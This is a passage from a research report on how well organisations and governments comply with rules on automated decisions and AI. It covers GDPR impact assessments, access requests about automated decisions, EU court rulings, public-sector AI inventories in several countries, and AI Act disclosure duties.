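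The recent studies are also less independent than they look. Iwaya and Alaqra worked on both the review and the 2025 interviews. A researcher who co-wrote the survey commented on the interview questions, and the two teams recruited through professional networks at about the same time. Some people may have taken part in both, so the studies' agreement on ad hoc methods is weaker evidence than it would be from two unconnected samples.

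### Regulators' decisions on missing or inadequate DPIAs

Individual cases provide firmer evidence that a particular organisation broke the rules, because a regulator has examined the system as well as the paperwork.

In August 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor, or about €19,000, over a school's three-week trial of facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The school board had written a risk assessment, but the authority found that the document did not properly assess the risks to the pupils or whether the system was proportionate. The authority, which had learned about the system from the press, also decided that the board should have consulted it before the trial.

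In June 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho, part of the Glovo group, €2.6 million, in part for not carrying out a DPIA. The authority ruled that Foodinho needed one because it used algorithms to score its riders and let those with higher scores choose their working hours first. The fine also covered several other breaches, including a lack of safeguards against unfair automated decisions, so it does not show how large a fine for the missing DPIA alone would have been.

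The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office took a different course with Snap, which added a chatbot called My AI to its Snapchat app in 2023. Snap had written a DPIA before the launch. In October 2023 the regulator provisionally found that the DPIA did not adequately assess the risks, which were particularly important because many users were aged 13 to 17. Snap revised the document, and in May 2024, when the chatbot had been available for more than a year, the regulator accepted the new version and closed the case without a penalty.

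Checking only whether a document existed would have caught Foodinho but missed the other two. All three systems were visible to the people who used them or worked under them, so published decisions probably underrepresent software that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims in the background.

### Why there is no compliance rate for the whole economy

No known study reliably estimates how many organisations across the economy comply with the DPIA duty. To make such an estimate, a researcher would need to know which organisations carry out high-risk processing, whether each has a DPIA, and whether the document is adequate. There is no central register of DPIAs. In Hansen and colleagues' survey, only 7% of respondents said their organisation published its DPIAs, while 41% said it shared them with outsiders on request.

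Publication is uncommon among EU institutions too. In 2024, eight of the 72 had a policy of publishing DPIAs. The 2020 report counted 12 that published summaries, but the two it quoted were still considering or planning to do so. Some institutions feared that a published DPIA would reveal security weaknesses, and others pointed out that the law did not require publication. A summary could leave out the security details, but it would give researchers less material for judging the assessment's quality.

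A national data protection authority could produce a much better estimate without new powers. It could draw a random sample of banks, employers or hospitals, ask each for a list of its automated systems, and demand the threshold assessment and any DPIA for each one. The list matters most, because the authority could use it to find cases where an organisation should have written a DPIA and did not. Staff are already stretched, and this work would leave them less time for complaints. But even a sample of 100 organisations would be larger than the sample in either 2025 study, and it would include organisations that would never have volunteered.

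## Testing the right to information about automated decisions

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask a company how it made an automated decision about them, and researchers have tested compliance by making such requests. Most companies replied, but few explained how they made their decisions. It is often unclear whether a poor explanation broke the law, because a company may owe no explanation if a person took part in the decision.

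### How a test request works

1. A customer or worker writes to a company, usually citing Article 15, and asks how it made an automated decision, such as the price of an insurance policy.
2. The requester waits for the legal deadline. The company has one month to answer, and can take two more for a complex request if it explains the delay within the first month.
3. Researchers grade the answer. They check whether it arrived on time, whether it is complete, and whether an ordinary person could learn from it how the company reached the decision.

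An unanswered request for information is easier to interpret than a missing bias audit on an employer's website. The employer may have had no duty to publish an audit, but a customer who asks about a premium knows that the insurer set a price and holds their data, and the insurer must reply even if it made no automated decision. An insurer that ignores a properly delivered request until the deadline has passed has almost certainly broken the law.

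The requester usually does not know whether software made the decision. *Please understand we cannot provide further information* (Wulf and Seizov, 2022) surveyed 835 British consumers and found that 56% did not know whether an algorithm had ever made a decision about them. A company's claim that a person decided is therefore as hard for an outsider to check as a New York employer's claim that the law does not cover its software.

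### Who sent the requests

The most closely controlled tests concern home insurance. *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (Dexe, Ledendal and Franke, 2020) covered seven companies that held 90–95% of the Swedish market. Researchers later repeated the test in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Poland, bringing the total to 26 insurers. One customer of each insurer sent a standard request in the local language. Home insurance suited the test because many people have it, the policies are similar, and customers can share the replies without revealing sensitive information such as health details. In a separate test in spring 2021, 12 customers sent a standard request to 11 German household insurers.

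Wulf and Seizov asked a wider range of organisations how they used AI and automated decisions. The 100 companies and public bodies included banks, airlines, online shops and tax offices. The researchers chose organisations that already had dealings with their team or colleagues.

For ride-hail and delivery workers, an automated decision can affect pay or end a job. Privacy International's *Managed by Bots* describes more than 500 requests to seven companies, including Uber, Deliveroo and Amazon Flex. Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit that helps these workers use their data rights, filed the requests.

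The most recent figures come from noyb, an Austrian privacy group that brings legal complaints against companies. Its *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) covers 121 requests for personal data connected with its cases since 2018. These were general requests and did not necessarily ask about automated decisions.

| Requests | Sample | Replied | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home insurers in five countries, 2018–2021 | 26 insurers | 24 (92%) | No complete explanations |
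| German household insurers, 2021 | 11 insurers | 10 (91%) | 4 (36%) gave some information about data and logic |
| Wulf and Seizov | 100 organisations | 100 | 46 addressed the specific questions |
| Worker Info Exchange | More than 500 requests to seven companies | No rate given | No share given |
| noyb, since 2018 | 121 requests | About 70% | 16.5% satisfactory |

The last column cannot be averaged because each group used a different standard. Wulf and Seizov's sample of 100 replies may also overstate how often organisations answer, because the researchers set out to analyse disclosures and may have left out organisations that sent none.

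### Late and missing replies

Researchers can disagree even about whether a reply was late. The researchers in the five-country test identified only three clear violations among the 26 insurers, two that never replied and a Swedish one that took too long. They did not count two Polish replies that arrived one and two weeks late, or a Dutch reply that took 44 days. The systematic review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) counts three of the seven Swedish replies as unduly delayed, although the original researchers found only one clear breach among them.

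The results also depend on how persistent the researchers are. Wulf and Seizov waited a median of 12 days for an answer, and 112 days for the slowest. Sixty-four organisations gave the information after the first message, but 15 did so only after four to eight messages. A researcher who stopped after one message would have recorded 36 failures, whereas Wulf and Seizov recorded none.

Workers faced further obstacles. In a submission to Europe's data protection authorities, Worker Info Exchange (2022), which campaigns for these workers, complained that most of the companies rejected its method of proving workers' identities. It also said that Uber contacted workers directly after the organisation filed requests on their behalf. Companies have good reason to check who is asking for someone's data, but a worker who must make the request alone may find it harder to understand the reply or challenge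 a refusal.

noyb's low success rate probably reflects its choice of companies. Its requests relate to legal cases, and a company that answers properly is less likely to become the subject of one. By contrast, *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found the process satisfactory for nearly all the major online services it examined. noyb argues that people without legal help would get worse results than it did, which may be true for the same companies but does not make its sample typical.

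### What the answers explained

Outside Sweden, 12 of the 19 home insurers named at least some of the data they used to set prices. Across all five countries, insurers most often mentioned the customer's address. They rarely explained how much each factor affected the price. Two Danish insurers listed the exact discounts they had applied. Others gave only generic examples, or cited business secrecy and refused to give details.

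An incomplete answer did not necessarily break the law. The GDPR requires information about the logic of automated decisions "at least" in the cases that Article 22 covers, and some language versions of the regulation suggest that the duty extends to other automated decisions. A slightly higher home insurance premium might affect the customer too little to fall under Article 22. If so, an insurer that listed a few factors may have disclosed more than it had to.

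In the German test, two customers of the same insurer sent the same request to the same email address and received different answers. The five-country test had only one customer for each insurer, so a poor reply there may have come from one badly informed employee rather than from company policy.

Many organisations in Wulf and Seizov's test relied on standard text instead of writing an answer to the question. Of these, 32 copied their privacy policy or referred the requester to it, and another 22 sent a standard GDPR response. Only half of the replies used clear language. The meal-kit company HelloFresh explained that it used data such as how many boxes a customer had received, and when they had paused orders, to choose which offers to send. Booking.com promised "suitable measures" to protect people from automated decisions, but named only one, the right to obtain human intervention.

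A clearly written answer can still be incomplete or false. When researchers compared replies from 2018 and 2023, they found that Amazon and Apple had left data out of the earlier ones. A requester in 2018 might have graded those replies as complete, so tests of this kind can overstate compliance.

In *The right of access in automated decision-making*, Custers and Heijne (2022) surveyed data protection authorities in 30 countries, received replies from 21, and interviewed experts from seven privacy organisations. Respondents thought companies should provide most of the types of information the survey listed, but they too reported that companies rarely did so and often cited trade secrets. Regulators and campaigners hear mainly from people with complaints, so they may underestimate how often requests succeed.

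Workers can sometimes learn about a system from their own records when the company does not explain it. In a project with Worker Info Exchange, 258 Uber drivers shared data on more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Researchers used the data to study how long drivers waited for jobs, among other things. Some requests for data therefore produced detailed records, but researchers cannot tell from this project how many failed, because only drivers who had obtained their data could take part.

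### Adding a human step

Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, so a company can argue that it does not apply if a person was involved. The legal overview *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgement and therefore appears to fall outside the rule.

Several insurers used this argument in their replies. A Finnish company said that an insurance officer took part in the calculation and made the final decision. A Polish company said its software had an "auxiliary, not a decisive, function". Both statements may be true, but the customers could not find out whether the employees ever changed a price.

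Europe's data protection authorities have tried to limit the argument. Under their joint guidelines, a token check is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Applying that standard requires finding out what the reviewer does.

Court cases against Ola and Uber in Amsterdam show how much depends on evidence of human involvement. In March 2021 a court ordered Ola, a ride-hail company, to explain an algorithm that fined drivers for invalid rides with no human involved in the decision. On the same day it rejected a request from drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber's privacy statement indicated that such decisions were fully automated, but the court accepted that Uber's staff had played a significant part, which the drivers did not dispute. In April 2023 an appeal court largely sided with the Uber drivers and found that the company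 had not shown that its staff's role was more than symbolic.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The problem takes a different form when one company produces a score and another makes the decision. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked the German credit bureau SCHUFA about the information behind the refusal. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

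In December 2023, the CJEU (2023), the EU's Court of Justice, considered the three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

- **There must be a decision.** The court interpreted the word broadly enough to include calculating a credit score.
- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's calculation of the score met this condition.
- **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected the applicant.

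The court concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision when the score played a "determining role" in granting credit. If the court had ruled otherwise, nobody might have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the bank would not have the information needed to explain it.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human step after the software, but a score that is only one of several important factors may still fall outside the rule. The case also involved two organisations, so it did not directly settle what happens when a company's own employee approves its software's recommendation. The same reasoning could apply if the employee nearly always agrees.

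A regulator could look at how often employees overrule the software. If they changed two of 1,000 recommendations, their review might be nominal, or the recommendations might have been good. To find out which, the regulator would need to examine some of the cases and ask how long the employees spent on each. Someone who sends a test request normally sees none of this evidence.

### What counts as a meaningful explanation

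In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU set a standard for the explanation itself. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, although the assessment had reached the opposite result.

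An Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had complied, even though the company had provided nothing further. In the later proceedings, a court-appointed expert recommended disclosing the mathematical formula and the value the company had assigned to the woman for each factor.

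The CJEU decided that a person is entitled to a concise and understandable explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had lived at her address for two more years.

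A company also cannot cite trade secrets to refuse all information. If it believes an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Many of the insurers' replies would probably fail this standard, because they listed factors without explaining how they affected the customer's price. However, the ruling concerned decisions under Article 22, and the court did not decide whether that article covers home insurance pricing.

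### Practice since the rulings

No known study has measured whether explanations of automated decisions improved after these rulings. The insurance requests date from 2018 to 2021, and the comparison of online services was published in 2025 but used replies from 2018 and 2023. noyb's figures extend into 2026 but combine eight years of general requests, so they cannot show a change after either judgment.

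Researchers could cheaply repeat the five-country insurance test by sending the same request to the same companies and checking whether more of them now explain how a customer's data changed the price. With only 26 insurers, the test could detect only a large improvement. To check whether each insurer's answers are consistent, researchers would also need to send requests from more than one customer per insurer.

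### Motivated requesters and recognisable tests

People who take part in these tests are better prepared than most. The insurance researchers recruited many colleagues and acquaintances as volunteers, and gave them a request that cited the law. One participant in the German test thought such a formal letter would encourage the insurer to answer more carefully. In Wulf and Seizov's consumer survey, only 10% of respondents had ever asked a company about their personal data. An ordinary customer with a vaguer question might receive a worse answer from the same company.

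Companies may also recognise a test, especially if several customers send the same unusual letter. A company that suspects a test might answer more carefully than usual or try to refuse. The five-country study used one customer per insurer partly to avoid raising suspicion.

In March 2026 the CJEU ruled in *Brillen Rottler* that a company may sometimes refuse even a person's first request as excessive. McCluskey of the law firm Goodwin Procter explains that this covers requests made as part of a deliberate attempt to generate a compensation claim. Researchers normally have no such aim, and the ruling is likely to have limited practical effect, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

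The Digital Omnibus proposal could further restrict requests. According to noyb, it would limit the right of access to "data protection purposes", so an employer could reject a request from someone seeking records for a dispute over unpaid hours. Researchers could argue that checking GDPR compliance is a data protection purpose, but drivers and couriers who want their data to challenge their pay would have a weaker case.

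## Official counts of AI systems used by governments

Official auditors can enter a government agency, question its staff and ask for a list of every system it uses, whereas a customer who asks a company about an automated decision sees only one reply. If auditors also work out which systems the rules cover, they know how many the agency should have reported and can calculate a true compliance rate. Few auditors have done this, and most official counts still start from what agencies choose to report.

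### Laws and internal rules

Legislatures imposed some of the duties on public bodies, while governments set others for their own staff and can change those without new legislation.

| Government | What public bodies must do | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Report algorithmic tools every year | City law |
| New York State | Report AI that directly affects the public | State technology policy, and a law signed in late 2024 |
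| United States | Publish a yearly inventory of AI uses | Executive order of 2020, later a federal statute |
| United States | Apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI | White House memorandum |
| Netherlands | Enter high-risk systems in the national algorithm register, a central public list | Government policy |
| United Kingdom | Publish a record of tools that influence decisions about the public | Government policy |
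| Canada | Assess automated administrative decisions and publish the result | Government directive |

### New York City

Before it audited DCWP, the State Comptroller's office examined how the city itself used AI. The 2023 audit looked at the agencies responsible for child welfare, policing, schools and buildings from January 2019 to November 2022. According to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023), none of the four had a formal policy for tracking what its AI tools were for or what they did. Only the child welfare agency kept detailed records.

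City agencies reported 23 tools for 2020, but the city published only 16. The city had advised that some of the unpublished tools, from the Department of Probation, did not need to be disclosed. The auditors also found that the Department of Education had not reported a tool that used AI to write personalised lesson plans. The Department of Buildings said it used no AI, but it allowed approved inspectors of building façades to use it. The department did not know which tools the inspectors used and did not think it was responsible for overseeing them.

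The published share, 16 of 23, is not a compliance rate. The rules may not have covered some of the seven missing tools, and the 23 did not include tools that agencies had failed to report.

In 2020 the reporting duty came from a mayor's executive order. A city law, Local Law 35, has since replaced it. OTI, the city's technology office, explains the test in *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). An agency must report a tool only if it uses AI or similar data analysis, makes or assists decisions about policy, and materially affects the public. The number of tools reported has grown every year:

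| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools reported | 31 | 46 | 55 | 86 |
| Agencies reporting at least one tool | 11 | 14 | 13 | 19 |

In 2025, 39 of the 58 participating agencies, including the Department of Buildings, reported no tools. The rise from 55 to 86 tools could mean that agencies used more AI or that they disclosed more of it. Only two offices were new to reporting that year, and they listed two tools between them, so new participants account for very little of the rise. The city had also recently added 24 offices to the process, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024), but the number of agencies reporting a tool fell slightly that year.

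OTI gives the date an agency first used each tool, so a researcher could look for tools that were first reported years later. If such a tool had met the test all along, the agency should have reported it earlier.

OTI leaves that kind of checking to the agencies. At a City Council hearing in October 2024, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked what the office did when its list disagreed with the Comptroller's findings. OTI's Alex Foard answered that the office sometimes discusses tools with agencies and gives them guidance, but that the law makes each agency responsible for reporting its own tools (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024).

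A follow-up published by the Comptroller's office on 27 August 2026 found that by April the city had only partly carried out each of the three 2023 recommendations. The city had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun to develop a risk assessment. But Smart Cities Dive reports that OTI had still set neither requirements for approving tools nor procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that agencies took part in risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis", and that the city still had no complete inventory.

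Reporting is compulsory, but it relies on each agency to recognise which of its tools count. OTI responded to the audit by pointing to the record number of tools in its latest report. That number does not contradict the auditors' criticism, because a longer list can still be incomplete.

To add an outside check, the City Council passed laws in 2025 requiring an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will evaluate agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. By late summer, City Hall had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing about the office's work.

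### New York State

In April 2025 the Comptroller published a similar audit of four state agencies, responsible for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. The state had no inventory of its AI systems for the auditors to check. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* reports that none of the four had regularly reviewed its AI for accuracy or bias. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from the state's AI policy, although the state's technology office had determined that the policy applied.

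The technology office published a first inventory on 30 December 2025. It listed 19 programs from only 13 of about 100 agencies. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, compared the list with contract records and agencies' own publicity and found several systems missing. One was the motor vehicle department's facial recognition software, in use since 2010, which the auditors had singled out eight months earlier.

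The inventory also omitted the State Police entirely, although the agency uses Dataminr, a service that monitors online information for threats. The state's homeland security division uses the same service and listed it.

These omissions are not all violations, because agencies can ask the technology office to withhold a system for safety or privacy reasons. The office has not disclosed how many did. The public therefore can't tell whether a missing system breaks the law, the same null compliance that job seekers face when they find no bias audit. The office's director told legislators that the list was probably "smaller than it should be" and guessed that agencies had withheld some entries. According to a disclaimer on the inventory, the office did not independently validate it.

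The technology office has since given agencies more training and documentation. But in June 2026 it narrowed the reporting duty from "state entities" to "state agencies" and dropped a requirement that some agencies do their risk assessments with its staff. The second inventory is due on 30 December 2026.

### US federal inventories

An executive order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later wrote this requirement into law. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked how agencies had implemented this order, an earlier one and a 2020 statute. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that the government had met 45 requirements, and could verify fewer than 40%.

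The researchers also looked for inventories from up to 220 agencies, and nearly half had published none. Some of those agencies were known to use machine learning and so had something to report. Their missing inventories are therefore stronger evidence of non-compliance than a missing bias audit on an employer's website. The search could still have missed documents that agencies submitted without publishing.

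The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, could see those submissions. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its auditors reviewed 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which had submitted inventories with a total of 1,241 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 inventories, or 25%, gave complete information on every use. The auditors found that:

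- 13 agencies left out required details, such as whether a system was already in use;
- nine agencies included research projects that the instructions excluded, 277 in all;
- two agencies listed uses that they later decided were not AI; and
- four agencies listed some uses twice.

This compliance rate measures whether agencies filled in the inventory correctly. GAO compared the entries with the instructions but did not search the agencies for systems they had left out. Many of the mistakes disclosed more than the instructions required, since the research projects alone made up 22% of the entries. Some agencies had misread the instructions. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) entered "FDA approved" as the stage of development because none of the options fitted its systems.

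Such a review can miss AI uses. The Small Business Administration told GAO that it had none to report for the 2022 inventory, but according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it had several at some point before 2025. The agency did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. Officials could not determine why they had published nothing earlier, and blamed staff turnover and a lack of records.

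#### Why the totals are hard to interpret

US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that this was 69% more than in 2024 and five times the 2023 total. Some of the growth is real, but changes in reporting can also greatly affect the totals. NASA listed 390 uses for 2022, 18 for 2024 and 425 for 2025. Its spokesperson told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that the latest jump did not reflect a major change in how NASA used AI. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA had started to include research and development uses that it had previously left out.

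NASA's 407 additional entries account for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. A longer inventory may therefore mean more AI, better compliance or just a different reading of the instructions.

#### The deadline for high-impact systems

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI (AI that could significantly affect the public) or stop using it. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. An agency can waive a safeguard that would seriously obstruct its work, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires it to report the waiver.

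Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, 12.3% of the total. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information on safeguards. This figure is one of the few non-compliance rates that cover a whole government and have a known denominator. But it measures missing information, and an agency may have tested a system without filling in the form. The figure may also leave out corrections that agencies made around the deadline of 3 April 2026.

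FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by that date. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes several responses:

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Completed the information | VA, for 90 high-impact systems in operation |
| Withdrew systems | VA retired four systems or moved them back to an earlier stage; the Department of Labor paused or ended any that fell short |
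| Removed the high-impact label | The Environmental Protection Agency, for a records system; the Department of Energy, for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot |
| Posted no update and did not reply | The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services |

Removing the label may have been correct, because an office assistant such as Copilot often has no direct effect on the public. But relabelling can also raise an agency's compliance rate without making any system safer. If six of an agency's ten high-impact systems have all the safeguards, its rate is 60%. If the agency then decides that the other four are not high-impact, its rate becomes 100%.

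The definition gives agencies discretion to do this. A system is high-impact only if its output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action, a test much like the one DCWP uses for hiring software. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had previously labelled as affecting rights or safety, 175 were then labelled high-impact and 32 were not. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

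Agencies across the government placed 110 uses in a new category for systems they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis for it.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch government introduced its algorithm register after a childcare benefits scandal in which officials, relying partly on algorithms, wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) later asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. All 70 replied, according to the full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*.

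The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that central government organisations listed 433 AI systems, of which 120 were in regular use and 167 were experimental. Only 5% of the systems were in the register, and the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them.

The 5% is the share of systems listed in the register. It is not a compliance rate, because not every system has to be registered, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) notes. The total also includes experiments and systems that organisations had stopped using. Five per cent of 433 is about 22 systems. Even if all 22 were among the 120 in regular use, only about 18% of those 120 would have been registered. To calculate a compliance rate, the auditors would have needed to establish which systems were high-risk.

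Van Noordt (2024), presenting the results for the Court of Audit, reported that the organisations had classified most systems as minimal risk without a formal assessment. One organisation admitted that it expected to reclassify some systems once it assessed them properly. High-risk systems face more requirements under the EU's AI Act, so organisations have a reason to choose a low rating. DutchNews (2024) reported that the Court of Audit's Ewout Irrgang told a broadcaster there was "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky".

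Inconsistent definitions make the counts more uncertain. The legal overview *Netherlands* (2026) finds no national act that defines automated administrative decisions. Dutch authorities rely on policy documents, which define and categorise the systems differently.

In an earlier audit in 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit used a framework it had developed in 2021 to assess nine algorithms that the government was using, some simple and some complex. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that six of them failed. Nine algorithms are too few for a national estimate, but the auditors examined the systems themselves instead of relying on a questionnaire. They also warned that withdrawing an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for care budgets, staff had more manual work and received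 fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Progress was slow after the 2024 count. In August 2025, the Dutch cabinet acknowledged in a letter to parliament that organisations were still registering too few systems, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op Rapportage AI- en Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

### The United Kingdom and Canada

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body explains what a tool does, how it influences decisions and who is responsible for it. In February 2024, the government adopted a policy requiring central departments to use it. Of the 87 government bodies that replied to a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 32 were already using AI.

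In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no department had published a record since the rule took effect. The government released a batch of records the following month, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025. The timing suggests the criticism sped up publication, although departments may already have been preparing the records. The count does not give a compliance rate, because the standard covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public, and no complete list of those tools existed.

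Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before automating all or part of an administrative decision, and to publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. Systems at higher levels need stronger safeguards, such as expert review and a human who makes the final decision. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* presents this process as more rigorous than the US inventory.

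By April 2024, researchers at Western University in Ontario had listed 303 automated tools, nearly all of them federal, using news reports, parliamentary documents and information requests. The government had published fewer than 30 assessments. That gap overstates non-compliance, because many of the tools did not make or support administrative decisions, and the directive exempts systems that predate it.

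In 2025 Canada also launched a register of AI systems, with more than 400 entries. An auditor could now take the entries that involve decisions about people and check how many have a published assessment. This check would still miss systems that departments left out of the register.

### What deadlines and criticism changed

The largest measured improvement came in the United States. Under an executive order of 2019, only 12% of the agencies covered had published the required AI plans. A White House memorandum of 2024 required a new kind of plan, and 86% of large agencies had published one, or a written statement about whether they used AI, by October 2024. Stanford RegLab, a research group that includes one of the 2023 study's researchers, reports how quickly they did so:

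| Agencies | On time | By October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 major agencies | 19 (79%) | 24 (100%) |
| 11 other large agencies | 3 (27%) | 6 (55%) |
| Both groups | 22 (63%) | 30 (86%) |

The 12% and 86% figures cover different groups of agencies and different documents, so the improvement was probably smaller than it looks. Possible causes include the memorandum's deadline, its requirement that each agency appoint a chief AI officer, and greater White House attention to the subject than in 2019. Embarrassment over the 2023 study may also have contributed.

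The written statement probably made the results easier to interpret. An agency with no AI had to say so publicly, so publishing nothing became a sign of non-compliance rather than a sign that the agency might have no AI to report. Lawrence and colleagues had recommended that the government clarify how to interpret non-responses.

Publicly naming the agencies that fell short had less visible effect. GAO's 2023 report identified the 15 agencies with flawed inventories and told each to correct them. GAO still listed all 15 recommendations as open in its 2024 updates. The VA and the Department of Homeland Security had each supplied a newer inventory by then, but GAO still found gaps in both. Other agencies had set deadlines for later in 2024 or early 2025, so some may have fixed their inventories since.

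The difference may have more to do with the task than with the kind of pressure. A small team can write a plan, but to complete an inventory, an agency has to find every system in every office, including those its contractors use. New York City's partial progress three years after a critical audit also fits this explanation, because the auditors had asked for a working system of oversight.

Agencies did not reliably comply with statutes either. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for years although a statute required one, while every major agency published the plan that a memorandum required. The comparison is imperfect because the memorandum had some statutory backing too, as Congress had ordered the White House to issue guidance of this kind. But an agency that breaks either kind of rule usually faces criticism from auditors or legislators, not a fine.

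### Why companies may differ

Public bodies answered auditors more often than companies answered researchers. All 70 Dutch organisations replied to the Court of Audit, whereas about 7% of employers completed the survey in the New York website study. Government contracts are also easier to find. Zou used state contract records to identify a missing police system, but outsiders have no similar way to learn which hiring software a private employer has bought.

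Companies may also break the rules for different reasons than federal agencies do. Staff turnover, poor records and confusing instructions explain many of the federal failures. A large company with a central compliance department might avoid those problems, and the risk of a GDPR fine gives it a stronger reason to try. But a company that publishes an unfavourable result may invite lawsuits or lose customers, so it has more to gain from deciding that a rule does not apply.

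The Dutch 5% and the American 85% are therefore not reliable estimates for private employers, whose true figures could be higher or lower. The way agencies avoided duties is more likely to carry over to companies. Agencies had an incentive to give their systems a lower risk rating even though they faced no fine and no competitors, and companies that choose their own classification have at least as much reason to do the same.

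## Checks on disclosure by providers of generative AI

Anyone can test a generative AI product without the provider's help, for example by generating an image and checking the file for a hidden mark. It is usually clear that the law covers a well-known chatbot or image generator, so a missing mark or document is much stronger evidence of a violation than a missing bias audit is in New York.

Outside tests still cannot check everything, because some marks can be detected only with a tool that the provider controls. Outsiders can see whether a provider has described its training data, but they can rarely tell whether the description is true.

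### Which duties apply now

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots or apps. Article 53 covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into products. The same company often provides both.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed part of Article 50. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output (*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, 2026). The dates in the table come from that paper and two others, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

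| Duty under the AI Act | When it applies | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026 | Whether the product does so |
| Mark AI-made content in a machine-readable way (Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones | Whether a mark is there, if they have a detector |
| Label deepfakes (Article 50, a duty on deployers) | Since 2 August 2026 | Whether a label is there |
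| Publish a summary of the training data (Article 53) | Since 2 August 2025 for new models; from 2 August 2027 for older ones | Whether the summary exists and is complete, but rarely whether it is true |
| Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it (Article 53) | Same dates | Very little, because most of this is confidential |

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce Article 53 since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine under either article is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of free, open-source models must provide only the training-data summary and have a copyright policy, unless the model is among the most capable. Developers of the most capable models also have extra safety duties.

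California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to tell the public about their training data (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). The law took effect in January 2026.

### Testing image generators for marks

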